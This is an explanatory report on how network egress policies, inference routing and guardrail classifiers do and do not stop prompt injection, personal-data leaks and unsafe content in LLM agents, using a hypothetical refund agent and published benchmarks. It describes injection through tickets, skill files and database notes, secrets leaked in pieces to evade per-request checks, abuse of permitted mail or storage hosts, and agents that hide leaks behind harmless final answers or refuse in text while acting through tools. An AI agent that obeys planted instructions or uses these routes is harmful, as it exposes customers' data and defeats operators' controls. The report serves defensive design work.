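# Prompt injection, personal-data leaks and unsafe content in LLM agents: the limits of network policies and guardrail classifiers

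## LLM agents and the three kinds of failure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, such as a mail service or a database. The model calls these tools by writing requests in a fixed format. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move information between systems. Because agents can act as well as write, companies usually restrict them, often at the network level. An egress policy limits which outbound connections an agent may open, and a gateway chooses which model serves it. These controls mostly don't inspect the content of traffic, so a hostile instruction, a customer's account number or dangerous advice can pass over an allowed connection. To catch such content, companies can use guardrail engines, which are separate services that read an agent's inputs and outputs and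 allow, block or change them.

### The agent loop

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' tickets, queries the customer database and sends email through a service that the shop's egress policy permits. It reaches its model through a gateway that holds the credentials. The agent has no payment tool, so when it approves a refund, it emails the finance desk, which pays the customer.

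A customer writes in that a kettle arrived broken. What follows is a loop:

1. A member of staff asks the agent to handle the ticket. The agent framework, the software around the model, puts together one text from the shop's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the staff request and the ticket.
2. The framework sends that text through the gateway to the model.
3. The model replies with a tool call, here a request to look up the order in the database.
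4. The framework runs the query and adds the result, the tool output, to the end of the text.
5. The framework sends the longer text back to the model, which may ask for another tool, such as the mail service. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

All the information the model has about this ticket is in that one growing text, its context. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a framework for measuring agent security, represents the context as *z* = concat(*I*, *O*), where *I* is the trusted instructions (the operator's policy and the user's request), *O* is the untrusted observations (retrieved documents, web text, tool outputs), and "concat" means joined end to end. A conventional program separates commands from data with type systems and access checks, but in an agent the separation is often just a sentence in the prompt telling the model which part to trust.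 That sentence can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the untrusted text, but it is only more text in *z*, and the model still computes each next word from the trusted and untrusted text together.

In the refund agent, text crosses the boundary at ten points.

| Point | Direction | What passes | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | In | Refund rules, list of tools | The shop |
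| Staff request | In | "Handle this ticket" | The shop |
| Ticket | In | Free text, attachments | Any customer |
| Model request | Out, through the gateway | The whole context, customer data included | The framework |
| Model reply | In, through the gateway | Prose or a tool call | The model |
| Database query | Out | Search terms | The model |
| Database result | In | Names, addresses, orders, delivery notes | The shop, and customers who filled in the notes |
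| Mail | Out, through the permitted service | Recipient, message, attachments | The model |
| Mail service's response | In | Delivery status, bounced or returned text | The service and outside mail systems |
| Closing note | Out | Summary for staff | The model |

Outsiders can write some of the text that reaches the agent through the ticket, the database result and the mail service's response. The database result is easy to overlook because a delivery note that a customer typed a year ago comes back as tool output and looks like the shop's own data.

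### Prompt injection, leaked personal data and unsafe content

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, distinguishes two kinds by who supplies the text. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the operator's higher-ranking instructions. In an indirect injection, malicious instructions in third-party content divert the agent from the user's request. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in attacking agents, list emails, documents and code repositories as sources of such content. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that an attack may need no input from the user.

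For the shop, indirect prompt injection is the main concern. Suppose a ticket complains about a kettle but also includes a line, addressed to the model, asking it to email other customers' order histories to the sender. If the agent complies, the egress policy permits every connection it opens. The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's permissions. This agent could issue refunds nobody is owed and send customer records to a stranger, while an agent with wider permissions could also alter configurations or delete files.

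Personally identifiable information (PII) includes names, phone numbers, account numbers and anything else that identifies a person. An agent can leak PII because of an attack, as in the example above, or because it shares more than the task requires. For example, if the refund agent is asked to tell a courier about a damaged parcel, it might paste in the customer's whole database record when the courier needs only the order number. The shop cannot recall the email, the leak exposes the customer to fraud, and in many countries the shop must notify a regulator.

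OpenAI's tests in realistic workplace applications give some idea of how often an agent discloses data without a planted command. OpenAI made the tasks hard with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data in 4.3% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A written policy on when to stop and ask the user barely changed Astra's rate, at 4.5%, but lowered Sol's to 8.8%. These rates include disclosures of any data, not only PII, and the tasks are harder than ordinary office work, so neither model's results show the rate to expect in daily use.

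Content safety means keeping a model from producing or acting on material that a policy classes as harmful. The refund agent fails at this if a customer asks how to disable the kettle's overheating cut-off and the agent sends back working instructions. Someone may get hurt following advice that the shop gave in writing. An agent's actions need checking as well as its text. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a model refused a harmful request in its text while its tool calls carried the request out. OpenAI therefore grades actions as well as the final reply in its agent tests. An agent can also fail by being too strict, for example by refusing to read a customer's complaint because she uses alarming words to describe a burn from a faulty kettle.

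The three failures overlap, but injection is a way of gaining control over the agent, while leaks and unsafe content are bad results that can occur with or without an attacker. Even a perfect filter for injected instructions would not have helped with the courier's email.

### Detectors and their errors

Guardrail engines look for these failures with detectors. A detector is a classifier that gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of bad texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

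Suppose the shop receives 1,000 tickets in a week and 20 of them contain injected instructions. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 18 of the 20, a true-positive rate of 90%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless tickets, a false-positive rate of 5%. Staff then have 67 flagged tickets to review, and only 18 of them, about a quarter, are attacks. If the shop raises the threshold to 0.8, the detector might flag 14 attacks and 10 harmless tickets. The false-positive rate falls to about 1% and most of the flagged tickets are attacks, but the detector misses six attacks instead of two.

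No threshold removes this trade-off as long as some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it deliberately set a wider safety margin for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than on earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests in return for more confidence about catching harmful ones. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of the flagged tickets are harmless, even at the same false-positive rate. If only 2 of the 1,000 tickets were hostile, the detector with the 0.5 threshold would flag about 50 harmless tickets to catch those two.

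### How far models resist injection unaided

A shop might not need injection detectors if its model ignored planted instructions. Developers train models to do this, and ClawSafety, from April 2026, is a demanding test of how well that training worked on the models of that time.

Wei and colleagues built 120 cases, eight for each combination of five professional settings (software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and computing infrastructure) and three attack channels. The channels were emails, web pages and skill files, which contain working instructions that the agent treats as procedure. In each case, the attacker could write to only one channel. Each case ran for up to 64 turns, with more than 40 turns of ordinary work before the agent encountered the hostile text. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful act in full, for instance by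 putting a secret value into a draft email. The researchers ran each case three times, took the majority outcome, and reported a total of 2,520 trials.

On OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1. Attacks worked more often through channels that an agent tends to trust more. Averaged over all the set-ups, they succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. Stealing data was the easiest harm to cause, succeeding 65% of the time even against Sonnet 4.6 and 93% against GPT-5.1. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

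These rates are high partly because the researchers refined their attacks against leading models. They therefore reflect the success of a patient attacker, not of the average hostile email. Longer conversations also raised the rates. On a sample of eight finance cases, the success rate against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.0% in 10-turn conversations to 77.5% in 64-turn ones.

Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, which adds egress control, file isolation and inference routing (sending model requests through a gateway). Attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time, against 40.0% without those controls. This is weak evidence that the controls made anything worse, because the NemoClaw percentages fit a set of 72 cases better than the full 120, so the two runs may not have used the same cases. The researchers also intercepted every outward-facing action,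 so they did not test whether the egress policy would have stopped a forbidden connection. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if network controls do little to stop a model from being misled by what it reads.

All five models now have successors, and their developers report large gains during 2026. The reported figures also vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With added safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

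By May, safeguards made far more difference, at least for browser agents. Attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to VentureBeat. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder reports no successful attacks on the browser agent across 129 test scenarios.

Gray Swan, a security firm that develops attack tests for AI systems, maintains a broader benchmark of indirect injection, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra in September, on 1,810 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. It ran that test with safeguards enabled,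 so the 8.5% does not measure the model alone. The 2.0% and 8.5% are also not directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both sets of results, scores 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other.

In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. This is compatible with Gray Swan's 8.5%, because the internal figure is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's measures whether any of 15 tries gets through. Gray Swan's measure is closer to the shop's situation, since a customer whose first ticket fails can send another. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, does not regard indirect injection as a problem that can be solved once and for all. The figures for Opus 5 and Astra are already a little old, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month.

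## What egress policies and inference routing check

Because even the newest models sometimes follow planted instructions, companies also limit what a misled agent can reach. NemoClaw does this with OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes. A sandbox is an environment where a program can use only the files and connections that an operator has allowed. OpenShell restricts files and system calls, and its network rules control which outside connections the refund agent can make.

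OpenShell is changing quickly. NVIDIA's product overview listed 0.1.7 as the latest version in November 2026. Some defaults now differ from those NVIDIA documented in the spring, so older guides can be out of date.

### The path of an outbound request

Suppose the refund agent wants to email the finance desk, and the program that runs it opens a connection to the mail service. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes roughly this sequence:

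1. The sandbox hands the connection request to a proxy that the agent does not control.
2. The proxy compares the host, the port and the binary (the program file that opened the connection) with the egress policy. If no entry matches all three, it refuses the connection.
3. The proxy looks up the host's network address and refuses internal addresses that the policy has not declared.
4. If the connection uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, the proxy decrypts it. This works because OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and sets up the programs inside to trust it.
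5. If the policy entry includes rules about individual requests, the proxy checks the method (such as GET to read or POST to submit) and the path (the part of the address after the host name).
6. The proxy swaps any placeholder credentials for real ones and forwards the request to the mail service.

OpenShell denies every connection by default, so an agent with an empty policy can't connect to anything. When the proxy refuses a connection, OpenShell shows the request to the operator, who can approve it. The agent can also draft a rule change for a developer to approve, as NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes. An operator's approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so a hasty approval can widen the policy for a long time.

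These checks work only if programs can't bypass the proxy. Until recently, OpenShell prevented that with a Linux network namespace, a private copy of the operating system's network connections. According to the earlier, May 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, the namespace's only link led to the proxy. The method now depends on the software that starts the sandbox. Docker and Podman turn off the container's networking and pass requests through a private channel, while a virtual machine gets no network device. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, uses its own network policies. These have no effect unless the operator has installed a network plugin that enforces them, so NVIDIA tells Kubernetes users to check that theirs does.

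The binary check identifies which program is making a connection, whereas ordinary firewalls often check only the destination. OpenShell can therefore let the agent's program reach the mail service while refusing a different program in the same sandbox. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of each authorized program on first use and refuses connections if the file later changes. This helps against malware that replaces a trusted program, but much less against prompt injection, because the program that sends the stolen order histories is the shop's own agent, running from its authorized, unaltered file. A policy entry can also match a program's ancestors, so a rule for the agent may cover scripts that the agent launches.

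The address check covers a narrower danger, that an attacker who controls a domain name could point it at a special internal address from which cloud machines can often get credentials. OpenShell blocks addresses of this type whatever the policy allows.

### Method and path rules

L4 (transport-layer) inspection checks the host and port of a connection. L7 (application-layer) inspection also checks the method and path of each web request. In OpenShell, an operator turns on L7 inspection by adding a "protocol" setting to a policy entry, with the value "rest" for ordinary web services.

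Without that setting, an entry has no rules about individual requests. As of May, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy passed the whole stream along without reading it in this case. The current version decrypts the connection and parses the web requests in it even without the setting. It also requires the host named in each request to match the host the agent connected to. But it allows every method and path, so the result for the refund agent is nearly the same. Once the mail service is on the list, the agent can send, read, delete or reconfigure anything its account permits.

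With the setting, operators can be much more precise. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists three presets: "read-only" allows the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, "read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH, and "full" allows everything. Operators can instead write their own rules, which match a method, a path pattern and, optionally, the query parameters at the end of the address. The shop could allow only POST requests to the path that sends mail. The agent could then no longer delete messages or set up automatic forwarding, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction to do so.

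Method and path rules start in audit mode by default, so the proxy logs a forbidden request and forwards it anyway. It blocks requests that break these rules only after the operator sets the entry to "enforce", although the check on host, port and binary blocks from the start. NVIDIA recommends beginning with audit mode to learn what normal work requires, which is sensible, but it is easy to forget to switch to enforcement afterward. In the schema's sample policy, the GitHub entry is set to enforce, but the entry for the npm package registry has the read-only preset and no enforcement setting. By the documented default, the proxy would log an attempt to upload a package to npm and let it through.

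Read-only access can also give a false sense of security, because it restricts only what the agent can change on the remote host. The agent still sends a URL with each read request, and it can put a customer's phone number in the path or query, even when the host is permitted. Rules on query parameters can prevent some of these leaks if the operator knows in advance what legitimate values look like.

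### The path of a model request

The refund agent's most frequent outbound request goes to its model and contains the whole context. Inference routing controls where that request goes and whose credentials it is billed under.

OpenShell's original method of routing inference uses the hostname inference.local, which works only inside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the proxy identifies requests to this hostname before it consults the egress policy. It then accepts only certain combinations of HTTP method and path, such as a POST to the chat endpoint, and rewrites the request. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, in a version from June 2026, gives the details.

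| Part of the request | What the agent sends | What the model provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | inference.local | The provider that the operator chose |
| API key | None, or a dummy value | The operator's real key |
| Model name | Anything | The model that the operator chose |
| Headers | Any | Only those on an approved list |
| Prompt | Instructions, ticket, customer data | The same text |

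This protects the key well, because the agent never has it and so cannot reveal it. A planted instruction also cannot switch the agent to a different provider through this route. However, the prompt still goes through unchanged.

In the procedure that *Inference Routing* sets out, every sandbox on a gateway uses the one provider and model that the operator configured. *How OpenShell Works* describes the component, which NVIDIA calls the privacy router, as routing requests according to cost and privacy policy, but the procedure has no step that would detect a customer's address in a prompt and divert it to a safer model. Whether the address stays inside the shop depends on whether the operator chose a model running on the shop's own machines or one hosted by an outside company, both of which work with inference.local.

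Most new NemoClaw installations now call the model provider's real host name instead of inference.local. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) record that version 0.0.132 made this change for new sandboxes using NVIDIA's hosted models, and version 0.0.133 extended it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and others. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* explains that the agent calls that host with a placeholder for the key, and OpenShell checks the destination, the binary and the path before inserting the real key. Older sandboxes keep using inference.local until someone recreates or switches them, and a few kinds of new sandboxes also use it.

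On the new route, a model request is much like any other outbound request, and the egress policy applies to it. The agent's own software now chooses the model and the timeout, so OpenShell supplies the credentials but doesn't rewrite the model name. The provider still receives the full prompt.

### Why the body of a request makes no difference

The refund agent's email is in the body of its request to the mail service. The rules described so far do not depend on the body, so they allow or block the request regardless of what the email says.

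Write a request as a pair (*x*, *b*). Here *x* is the host, port, calling binary, method and path, plus the query parameters if the operator uses them, and *b* is the body. The policy is a function *f* that returns "allow" or "deny". Since it decides on *x* alone, there is some function *g* for which *f*(*x*, *b*) = *g*(*x*). Now take two requests with the same *x* and different bodies, *b*₁ and *b*₂. Then

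*f*(*x*, *b*₁) = *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *b*₂).

The two requests will get the same verdict whatever their bodies contain. Neither better pattern-matching on hosts and paths nor a stricter operator would change this.

Suppose the shop uses the tightest policy that still lets the agent do its job. The policy allows the agent's program to send POST requests to the mail service's mail-sending path, and that entry is set to enforce.

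| What the agent tries to do | Host, method and path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the finance desk to pay a refund | Mail service, POST, sending path | Allow |
| Email other customers' order histories to a stranger, after an injection | The same | Allow |
| Email a customer's whole record to the courier | The same | Allow |
| Email instructions for disabling a kettle's overheating cut-off | The same | Allow |
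| Set up automatic forwarding to a stranger | Mail service, POST, settings path | Deny |
| Upload order histories to a stranger's server | Unlisted host | Deny |

The policy lets through the injection, the leak to the courier and the unsafe advice because each differs from the refund notice only in its body. It could stop them only by blocking the sending path, which would also keep refund notices from reaching the finance desk.

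Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails in a week, and 20 of them contain something that should not go out. A policy that allows the path stops none of the emails, and a policy that forbids it stops all 1,000. The policy's true-positive and false-positive rates on these emails are therefore always equal, at either 0% or 100%. The shop's hypothetical injection detector was far from perfect, but it did separate hostile tickets from harmless ones.

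Incoming text is even less constrained, because OpenShell's network rules match the agent's requests and have no field for the content of the reply. If the shop lets the agent query the customer database, any hostile delivery note in the results reaches the agent too. The rules may also do little to restrict the query itself. NVIDIA recommends the protocol setting "tcp" for programs that use a database's native protocol, and entries with that setting have no request rules, so a lookup of one order and a download of every customer's address would be treated the same way.

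Network rules can make *x* larger by reading part of the request body. OpenShell already does this in one case, GraphQL, a query language in which nearly all requests go to a single path and the body specifies the operation. Its rules can match the operation's type, name and root fields, which are the top-level items it requests. An operator could allow an operation that sends mail and forbid one that deletes a mailbox. But the recipient and text of the message would normally be arguments to the operation, which the rules do not match. The same-verdict argument still applies to whatever part of the body the policy does not check.

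The shop can redesign its services to move information out of the request body. For example, it could build a small internal mail service with a separate path for the finance desk, where the service fills in the recipient. If the agent could reach only that path, a planted instruction could not make it email a stranger. NVIDIA similarly recommends method and path rules for services whose methods and paths reveal what a request is for. This approach works well for actions with a short list of acceptable targets, but badly for customer correspondence, where the recipient can be anyone and the text has to be free-form.

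Checking free text requires a tool that reads it. OpenShell lets operators attach such a tool, and NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* recommends doing so when the operator cares about what the agent sends as well as which service it calls.

### NVIDIA's claims about data leaving the network

NVIDIA makes a much stronger claim for these controls in *What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves* (2026), a web page from March, which says that OpenShell "ensures no AI agent data leaves your corporate network". The page gives two main reasons: the proxy refuses every destination that the policy does not declare, and inference.local sends prompts to a model on the company's own infrastructure.

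NVIDIA warns operators in its security guide that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path," meaning a way to get data out without permission. It adds that the agent can send files, credentials or conversation history to any host it can reach.

The two statements are compatible only if every permitted host is inside the company, none of those hosts passes data to the outside, and the model runs on the company's machines. In that case, the claim is true for network traffic. The refund shop fails these conditions because its agent has to write to customers and couriers. A company that uses a hosted model also fails them, because its agent sends customer data to an outside provider on every turn, with the operator's approval and no attacker involved. The company's contract with the provider may allow this, but the data still leaves the network.

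The March page ends with a weaker claim, that "no unauthorized outbound data transfer can occur". This is closer to the truth if "unauthorized" refers to the destination, but it is wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, since nobody at the shop authorized emailing other customers' order histories to a stranger. NVIDIA's overview of the current version describes the protection against data exfiltration more accurately, stating only that the policy allows approved destinations and denies other outbound traffic.

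### What NemoClaw leaves to the agent

According to NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope*, NemoClaw handles sandbox isolation, network policy, file restrictions, internal-address checks and credentials. It leaves all application-layer security to OpenClaw, the agent inside the sandbox. Prompt injection detection is the first item on the document's list of controls for which NemoClaw adds no protection of its own.

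OpenClaw's own measures against injection are fairly simple. It searches incoming text for common attack phrases, strips out invisible characters and converts look-alike brackets to a standard form. It also wraps untrusted text, including web pages and search results, in randomly generated markers that show the model where that text begins and ends. NVIDIA states that these measures detect and neutralize injection attempts before they reach the agent.

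That is hard to reconcile with how often Wei and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in April, although OpenClaw may have improved since. Pattern-matching will probably also do poorly against attackers who choose their own wording. The markers help only if the model treats the text inside them differently from other text.

OpenClaw also restricts which tools the agent can call, and its checks on tool calls fail closed, meaning they block the call if an error occurs. Before installing a skill file, OpenClaw scans it for suspicious code, such as commands that read files and then contact the network. The scan seems well suited to detecting malicious software, but it would probably miss a skill file that gives the model harmful instructions in plain English.

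None of the controls NVIDIA lists detects personal data or harmful content. A shop that installed NemoClaw with OpenClaw and added nothing else would have some protection against injection, but it would depend on its staff and the model's own judgement to stop the courier's email or the advice about the kettle.

### How much an allowlist can stop

The limits described so far concern permitted hosts. An egress policy can be very effective at blocking connections to other hosts, and unlike anything written in a prompt, it works even if the model has been completely fooled.

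In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this at eBay. They built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and asked it to summarize a web page. The agent automatically fetched the page and added its text, including titles and descriptions meant for machines, to a context that also held a secret, such as an API key. The page contained a planted instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They recorded what arrived at that server, so they could measure actual leaks instead of inferring them from the model's prose.

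The researchers tried four places in the page for the instruction, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). No data reached it in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. The user asked for a summary and got one, but the agent had already leaked the secret through a tool call. A filter on the refund agent's closing note to staff could therefore miss almost every theft of this kind, because the note might truthfully say that the agent had handled the ticket.

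Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Some data got out in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. But the first request contained sensitive data in only 26% of the runs, down from 97%. Lan and colleagues also report 16% for the first three requests, which must be a mistake, since it can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone. This error doesn't affect the broader finding that checking one request at a time can miss a leak spread over several.

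The team then ran an ablation, testing defences one at a time. They used the simplest version of the attack, with the instruction in the main text of the page, and ran each set-up 30 times.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
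| Standing instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

In the allowlist row, the model followed the injected instructions in all 30 runs, but every attempt failed. This was certain in advance, because the software refused any domain that was not on the list, including the attacker's. The defence is attractive because its success does not depend on the model, so the same list would stop the same request from a much more capable agent.

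The defences in the prompt did far worse than the allowlist. When the prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands, 66.7% of the attacks still succeeded. Marking the content with tags made no difference, which is a little worrying for OpenClaw's markers, though a newer model might respond to them better. With 30 runs in each condition, the true rate behind the 66.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, so the small extra gain from combining the two defences may be chance. The gap between the prompt defences and the allowlist is much too large to be chance.

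The results for the filters in the lower half of the table deserve less weight. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing certain words, one of which appears in the researchers' example of an attacker's address. The filters for sensitive words and random-looking strings inspect a request that the model has already written, so they should not affect how often it attempts a leak, at least the first time. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a monitor is active, but their description of the filters doesn't explain how the model would know about the monitor. Something else in the set-up may have changed, so it would be unwise to conclude from these runs that simple content filters stop every leak.

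Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment favoured the attacker. They put the secret directly in the context, gave the agent minimal standing instructions and used a single small model. They suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. The 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest the opposite, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to how often a current agent would leak.

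The other limitation matters more for the refund shop. In the ablation, the attacker's domain was obviously foreign to the company, so the good and bad requests went to different hosts and a rule about hosts could separate them. Lan and colleagues point out that real attackers may be able to use a legitimate domain, for example by compromising a permitted site or by finding one that redirects visitors elsewhere. An attacker targeting the refund agent would need neither, because the shop permits its mail service, which delivers to anyone.

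Services with many customers pose a similar problem, because a host name identifies the company that runs the service but not the account that receives the data. A file-storage provider, for example, may keep the shop's files and an attacker's files under the same host name and use the credentials in each request to determine which account receives an upload. An egress policy that permits the host permits uploads to both accounts, unless something also controls the credentials.

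In May, NVIDIA advised operators not to add a model provider's host to the egress policy, because an agent could then reach it with a stolen or hardcoded key. The inference.local route avoids this problem by removing any key the agent supplies, but the newer route requires operators to allow the provider's host. *About Inference Routing* explains how OpenShell replaces its own placeholder with the real key, but not how OpenShell handles a request that already contains someone else's valid key. Narrow path rules would reduce the risk, for instance by allowing chat requests and refusing file uploads. Operators who rely on the newer route should test what happens when the agent sends its own key.

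## Where guardrail engines inspect an agent's traffic

OpenShell's network rules can't distinguish a refund notice from an email full of stolen order histories. A guardrail engine can do so by inspecting the text, but its detectors can only check the text they receive. An agent's text travels over several connections and in several message formats, and products differ a lot in which parts they pass to their detectors. The shop should therefore find out which parts each product passes on before it compares detectors.

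### Inspection points and NeMo Guardrails' five stages

NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA library for adding checks, called rails, to applications built on LLMs. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* sorts the rails into five stages. Input rails check what the user writes before the model receives it, and retrieval rails check documents fetched from a knowledge base. Dialog rails steer a conversation over many turns. Execution rails check tool calls, including their arguments and results, and output rails check the model's response before it reaches the user. Input and output rails are the most common. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains that an input rail can alter the text instead of blocking it, for example by masking sensitive data.

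The refund agent's user is a staff member who writes "Handle this ticket", so the request itself contains little to detect. The ticket is much riskier. An input rail checks both if the framework puts them in the same message, but it may not check the ticket at all if the agent fetches it with a tool, because the ticket then arrives as tool output.

Retrieval rails would help if the shop kept its returns manual in a searchable store. These rails could drop a passage containing planted instructions, or check it for sensitive data, as in an example from NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. But the agent queries the customer database with a tool, so the query results belong to the execution stage. Dialog rails add little here, since they control the order of a conversation and the refund agent mostly works alone.

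Checking tool output can stop a prompt injection in a delivery note before the model reads it. It is less useful for personal data, because a customer lookup is supposed to return a name and address, so a PII detector would flag nearly every result.

Tool-call arguments are probably the most valuable thing for the shop to check, because they contain the recipient and full text of an email before the agent sends it. The text alone may not show whether the email is acceptable. A customer's address is fine in an email to that customer but a leak in an email to a stranger, so the check must also take into account whose ticket the agent is handling. If the agent leaks a secret in pieces, as in some of Lan and colleagues' tests, each call may look harmless on its own.

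The final answer is a good place to look for dangerous advice or unsupported statements, but Lan and colleagues' tests showed that it reveals little about the agent's earlier actions.

### Checks inside the agent framework

Developers can build an engine into the software that runs the agent loop. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component that does this for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The component runs input rails before every model call and output rails after it, so a refund that takes three model calls goes through six rounds of checks. If an input rail blocks, the component skips the model call and ends the loop. If an output rail blocks, the component replaces the model's message with a fixed refusal that contains no tool calls, which also ends the loop.

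The rails read only the "content" field of each message, which holds prose, while tool calls go in a separate field. NVIDIA warns that neither input nor output rails check the arguments of a tool call, and gives the example of an email whose body contains a social security number. Tool results also bypass the input rails. From the second round on, the main new text is usually a tool result, so repeating the input checks adds much less protection than one might expect.

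Like network rules, guardrails may give a harmless action and a harmful one the same verdict. When a model calls a tool, the message's content field is often empty, so a guardrail that checks only that field may treat a refund notice and a theft of order histories as the same empty message.

Some output rails ask another LLM to judge the text, and they may flag an empty message as a violation instead of allowing it. Operators can avoid this by turning off the output rails, but NVIDIA cautions that doing so also removes the backup check on whatever entered through tool results.

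NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* recommends output rails as the main protection against bad tool results. It demonstrates them with a fake client-lookup tool that returns a threatening phrase instead of the client's ID. The phrase typically appears in the final answer when there are no rails or only input rails, but adding output rails makes the system refuse to answer.

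The demonstration works because the bad text ends up in the answer. If the tool result had told the agent to email a stranger, the agent could have sent the email before writing its answer, and the output rail might have had only an empty message to check. Output rails are therefore a reasonable defence against unsafe content in tool results, but a poor one against injection.

Execution rails are meant to close this gap, but they can check a tool call only if it passes through them. Red Hat, which includes both OpenShell and NeMo Guardrails in its plans for securing agents, describes execution rails as validating every tool call before and after it runs. In NVIDIA's demonstration, however, the application runs the tool itself and then passes the result to the library, so the library cannot stop the call.

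Other ways of installing the engine also have gaps. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains that the standard chat endpoint runs input and output rails. Developers can send tool payloads to a separate endpoint for checking, but they have to build that step into the agent. NVIDIA's Guardrails plugin for its NeMo Relay software checks tool results, but the plugin's remote backend does not support checks on tool inputs. Buyers of a "five-stage" engine should therefore ask which stages their integration runs.

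### The tool-result gate

Developers who control the framework can add the missing check on tool output themselves. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, calls this design the Tool-Result Boundary Gate. It works in three steps:

1. The gate intercepts a tool's output before the framework adds it to the context.
2. Several kinds of detectors examine the text and assign any attack they find to a category, such as data theft.
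3. Depending on the category or the tool, the gate blocks the text, flags it, or sanitizes it by quoting it in a way that marks it as data.

Munirathinam counts four research systems that adopted this idea independently between April and July 2026. One of them, Token-Flow Firewall, reports reducing attack success to 12.5% while letting through 97.4% of harmless traffic. The four may have less in common than this grouping suggests, since Munirathinam elsewhere describes another, ClawGuard, as checking the arguments of outgoing tool calls. Munirathinam's own prompt-shield project also includes such a gate.

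The gate delays every tool call, which can make an interactive agent unpleasant to use. False positives may be a bigger problem, because they break the agent's work without any obvious error. If the gate withheld a harmless database result, the refund agent might tell a customer that her order did not exist. Munirathinam considers restricting what the agent can do the strongest defence available, and does not present the gate as sufficient protection.

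A framework is a useful place for checks because it tracks where each piece of text came from. It can apply strict rules to a delivery note and looser ones to the shop's own instructions. But the checks run alongside the agent, and Red Hat argues that a manipulated agent can bypass controls in its own execution environment. This risk seems modest for the refund agent, which can only query a database and send mail, but serious for a coding agent that can edit files and run commands.

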